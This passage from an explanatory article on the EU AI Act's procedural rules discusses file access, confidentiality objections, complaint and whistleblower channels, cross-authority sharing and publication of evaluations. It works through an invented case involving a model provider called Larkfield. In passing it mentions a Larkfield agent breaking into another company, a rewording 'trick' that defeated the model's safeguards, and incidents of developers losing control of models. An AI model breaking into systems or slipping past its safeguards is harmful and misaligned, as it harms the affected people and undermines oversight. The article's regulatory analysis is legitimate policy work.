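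The regulation deals with this by giving different people different access once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings:

| Reader | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Larkfield's own staff | Documents cited in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed |
| Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for Larkfield | Almost the whole file, normally without redactions |
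| A downstream company whose complaint started the case | No right to see the file |
| Other companies and the public | No right to see the file |

Larkfield must give the Commission the outside advisers' names in advance. The advisers can't be Larkfield employees, and they can't pass on the documents or describe their contents to anyone who has not signed the same terms. The Commission can require them to read some documents on its premises. The EU uses much the same arrangement under the Digital Markets Act.

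CCIA Europe called the access too broad and wanted to limit it to people who need to know. It feared that source code and valuable trade secrets would leak, and objected that the Commission decides which redactions are necessary. The fear is reasonable, because an outside expert who has read Fenwright's test methods can't forget them and may advise another AI company a year later.

However, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people access to their own file. If Larkfield's advisers couldn't read Fenwright's reports, they couldn't show that the tests were flawed or that Fenwright ran them only after Larkfield's release. CCIA Europe's members could be in either company's position. The association asked in the same document for stronger rights of defence, which depend on seeing the evidence.

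Overall, the compromise seems fair. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside advisers, or redact it, if disclosure would do more harm than good, as it might with source code that has little to do with the case. Everyone who gets access may use the documents only for the case or for related proceedings under the AI Act, so Larkfield couldn't use Fenwright's reports to improve its next model.

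The arrangement has two weaknesses for Larkfield. Its outside expert can read the reports but can't ask Larkfield's engineers whether Fenwright's test would have worked on their model. The advisers have one week to request a version that Larkfield's staff can read, and the Commission will agree only if that version is indispensable to the defence.

Larkfield also has no right to see the internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel. If some panel members had doubted the alert that led to the case, Larkfield might never find out. The Commission can disclose such documents if it needs them to prove a breach, but the regulation doesn't mention disclosing them to help the defence.

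### One week to object to disclosure

The Commission can ask companies to mark what they consider confidential, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If a company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

If the Commission rejects a confidentiality claim, or finds an overriding reason to disclose the information, it must tell the company, which has one week to object. The Commission can then overrule the objection in a reasoned decision, but it must wait at least another week before disclosing anything. This gives the company time to ask an EU court to stop the disclosure. The Court of Justice required a similar opportunity in competition cases in its 1986 *AKZO Chemie* judgment.

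CCIA Europe considered one week too short when many documents are in dispute, and asked for extensions. If the Commission proposed to disclose 300 of Fenwright's documents, Fenwright would have to review 60 each working day. The Commission kept the one-week period. The regulation's general rule on extensions probably doesn't apply, because it covers time limits that the Commission sets, and the regulation itself sets the one-week period.

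But giving Fenwright more time reduces the time Larkfield has. In the earlier example, Larkfield receives the preliminary findings on 7 June 2027 and must answer by 28 June.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 June | The Commission tells Fenwright that it intends to disclose the reports |
| 16 June | Fenwright objects on the last possible day |
| 17 June | The Commission overrules the objection |
| 24 June | Earliest date on which Larkfield's staff can read the reports |
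| 28 June | Larkfield's answer is due |

Larkfield's staff would have four days with the reports before the deadline, including a weekend. If Fenwright got the extra week to object that CCIA Europe's proposal would allow, Larkfield's staff might not see the reports until after the deadline. A longer period for objections would therefore be fair only if the accused company's deadline were paused in the meantime. Better still, the Commission could settle most confidentiality disputes before it sends the preliminary findings.

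### Complaints, whistleblowers and the fear of retaliation

Providers are not the AI Office's only source of information. In August the European Commission announced three online channels:

| Channel | Who can use it | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream channel | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model | Suspected breaches by the model's provider |
| Whistleblower tool | People working with providers of models or systems | Possible violations of the Act |
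| Complaint tool | Any person or company | Suspected breaches by providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises |

The channels leave out some people who may know a lot. Calder Freight, the invented haulage company that a Larkfield agent broke into, doesn't build on Larkfield's model or work with Larkfield. It could use the complaint tool to report a Larkfield chatbot, but it's unclear whether it could report a model still in testing. It could also write to the AI Office, but no rule specifies what the office must do with the letter.

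Uuk argued that downstream companies need more protection because many depend on the provider they would be complaining about. The provider could retaliate by cutting off their access, worsening their service or raising prices. If these companies are afraid to complain, the AI Office loses a valuable source of information. He wanted the regulation to keep a complainant's identity confidential by default and allow disclosure only after a reasoned decision.

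The Commission did not add such a rule. It has promised on its website to treat information from its online channels confidentially, but that promise is weaker than a binding rule. The regulation's protection for "other confidential information" could cover a name, but the regulation also treats anyone who voluntarily supplies documents as agreeing to their possible disclosure under the rules on access to the file.

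An employee has better legal protection than a small company does. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive, which prohibits retaliation against people who report breaches they learn about through their work. However, many employees of the leading developers work in the United States, where they would have to rely on laws such as California's SB 53.

Even a strict rule against revealing identity would not always keep a complainant's name secret. The small security firm that discovered the classroom trick had typed it into Larkfield's model many times, so Larkfield could probably identify the firm by searching its logs. There is also a fair argument for telling Larkfield who complained, since the complainant might be a competitor with a reason to exaggerate.

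The Commission can avoid most of this conflict by repeating the test itself. Its case would then rest on its own evidence, so it would matter much less who first noticed the problem. This doesn't work for evidence that only one person could have, such as an employee's account of a meeting, and the Commission may then have to choose between protecting the source and using the evidence.

If a downstream company's complaint led to the proceedings, the Commission must let the company give its views before closing the proceedings without a fine. CCIA Europe opposed this requirement and wanted to leave the decision to the Commission. The Commission still makes the decision, though, and the complainant may be the first to notice that a supposed fix doesn't work. Uuk also proposed a formal way for researchers and civil society groups to submit evidence during proceedings, as they can in competition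 cases, but the Commission didn't adopt it.

### Sharing with other authorities

National authorities will sometimes need information that only the AI Office can get. If the Spanish authority from the first section can't finish investigating the recruitment tool because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office for that information under Article 75. The office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days, and the Spanish authority must keep what it receives confidential. National authorities can also ask the scientific panel for help through the AI Office, under rules published on EUR-Lex.

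The panel can ask the European Commission to send a provider a request for information if the panel needs it for its work. The Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, the experts raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported.

Sharing information with other countries is harder. Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign "regulatory authorities" that have agreed to protect it. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart are not regulators, so the provision may not cover them. The provider could consent to the exchange, but the authorities would again depend on the company they are checking.

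In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Virkkunen had called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, and that the EU had backed a plan, led by Finland and Norway, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Either would be much more useful if there were a legal way to share confidential test results.

Without such a route, authorities may duplicate each other's work. Bot Mutiny mentions an Axios report that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic its own demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October. If the two companies gave Brussels and Washington different accounts, both authorities might miss the discrepancy.

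### What the public gets to see

The procedural regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation, or even to say that one took place. It lets the Commission ask companies to mark the secrets in its decisions, which suggests that the Commission expects to publish at least some decisions. Journalists can request documents under the EU's general law on public access, but that law protects investigations and commercial interests, and EU courts usually presume that the Commission can keep competition files closed.

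Uuk proposed that the Commission publish a summary of each evaluation, with trade secrets removed. He argued that without these summaries, the media, civil society and the European Parliament can't judge how well the Commission enforces the Act. Publication would also help companies choose a model and let other developers check their own models for any weakness the evaluation found.

Secrecy also helps the provider control what the public learns. If the AI Office found two minor problems and one serious one, Larkfield could announce that it had fixed "the issues identified" without mentioning the serious one, and outsiders could not correct the misleading impression.

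Security is a good reason to keep some details secret. A list of the exact wordings that defeated Larkfield's safeguards would help attackers, and other developers could train their models to refuse only those wordings. But the Commission could still disclose that simple rewording had worked in most tests, which would tell an experienced attacker very little. It could also wait for Larkfield to fix the problem before publishing, but only until a set deadline, so that Larkfield couldn't block publication by doing nothing.

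Publication could also make companies less frank. This is a serious concern for voluntary reports of near misses, because a company may not write a report if it expects the report to be published. It is much less of a concern for evaluations, because the results are the Commission's own findings and Larkfield has to give access to the model whether or not the Commission publishes them.

A sensible rule would require a summary within about three months of the end of an evaluation, with a limited extension for unfixed security flaws. The summary would identify the model and version, the evaluators, the access and time they had, the risks they tested and the main results. The prompts, code and detailed methods would stay confidential.

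The US government has been secretive even about its framework for testing models. The EU publishes the rules its AI Office must follow, so a company or a journalist can argue that the office has broken them. In the US, outsiders can't easily tell whether officials are following the framework.

The Commission could still be more open about its requests for information. It has a reason not to name every recipient, since it can send a request without suspecting a breach, and customers might assume that the company had broken the rules. That reason is weaker when a company has not published a training-data summary, because the public can already see that it is missing. The Commission could also publish how many requests it sent, how many companies answered on time and how many needed a second letter, without revealing any company's secrets.
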